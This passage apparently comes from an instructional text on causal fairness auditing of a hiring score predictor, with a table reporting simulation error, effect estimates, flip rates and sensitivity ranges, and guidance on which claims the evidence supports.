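An audit can catch mistakes in a fitted causal model. The analyst uses the model to predict the average effect of changing the name on an application, then compares the prediction with the effect measured in the audit. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the model is wrong about that effect or the audited applications differ from the real ones. Agreement supports the model's estimate of the direct effect, but not its account of how group membership affected applicants' test scores.

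### A reporting table

Suppose a company plans to screen applicants with the score predictor, corrected by averaging each applicant's two predictions. It first tests the corrected predictor on the hiring model. It then runs the predictor on its own records, which contain two groups of equal size, and finds that it would accept 30 percent of group 1 and 26 percent of group 0. Finally, it audits its recruiters, who make the final decisions, and finds the same invitation rates as in the example above. It could report the results like this.

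| Metric | Known or inferred | Assumption | Result | Result when the assumption is relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AE in the simulation | Known from the equations and saved noise | The tool receives true counterfactual scores | 0 | 0.034 with random errors of 0.4 points; 0.06 if the group's effect on scores is underestimated by 0.4 points |
| Mean AE in the simulation | Known from the equations and saved noise | The tool's causal graph includes the arrow from group to score | 0 | 0.30 without that arrow |
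| ATE of the tool's decisions on company records | Inferred from acceptance rates | No hidden common causes | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 if a hidden cause can change the odds of group membership by a factor of 1.5 |
| Flip rate on company records | Inferred from acceptance rates | No hidden common causes, and moving to group 1 never costs anyone an acceptance | 4% | 4% to 56% if moving to group 1 can also cost people an acceptance |
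| Average effect of the name on recruiters' invitations | Measured in a randomised audit | The name changes only the perceived group | 3 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.4) | Same total effect, but an unknown part may come from perceived class or age |

The ATE range is calculated as in the region example, with Λ = 1.5. The flip rate is at most 30 + 26 = 56 percent, which would occur if everyone the tool accepted as a member of one group would be rejected as a member of the other. Both ranges ignore sampling error, so the company should also state how many records it used.

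On this evidence, the company could say that its tool corrects the simulated bias when the causal graph is right and the estimated scores are close to the truth. But more than half of the decisions might depend on group membership, so the company could not claim that the tool treats each real applicant as it would have if they had been in the other group.
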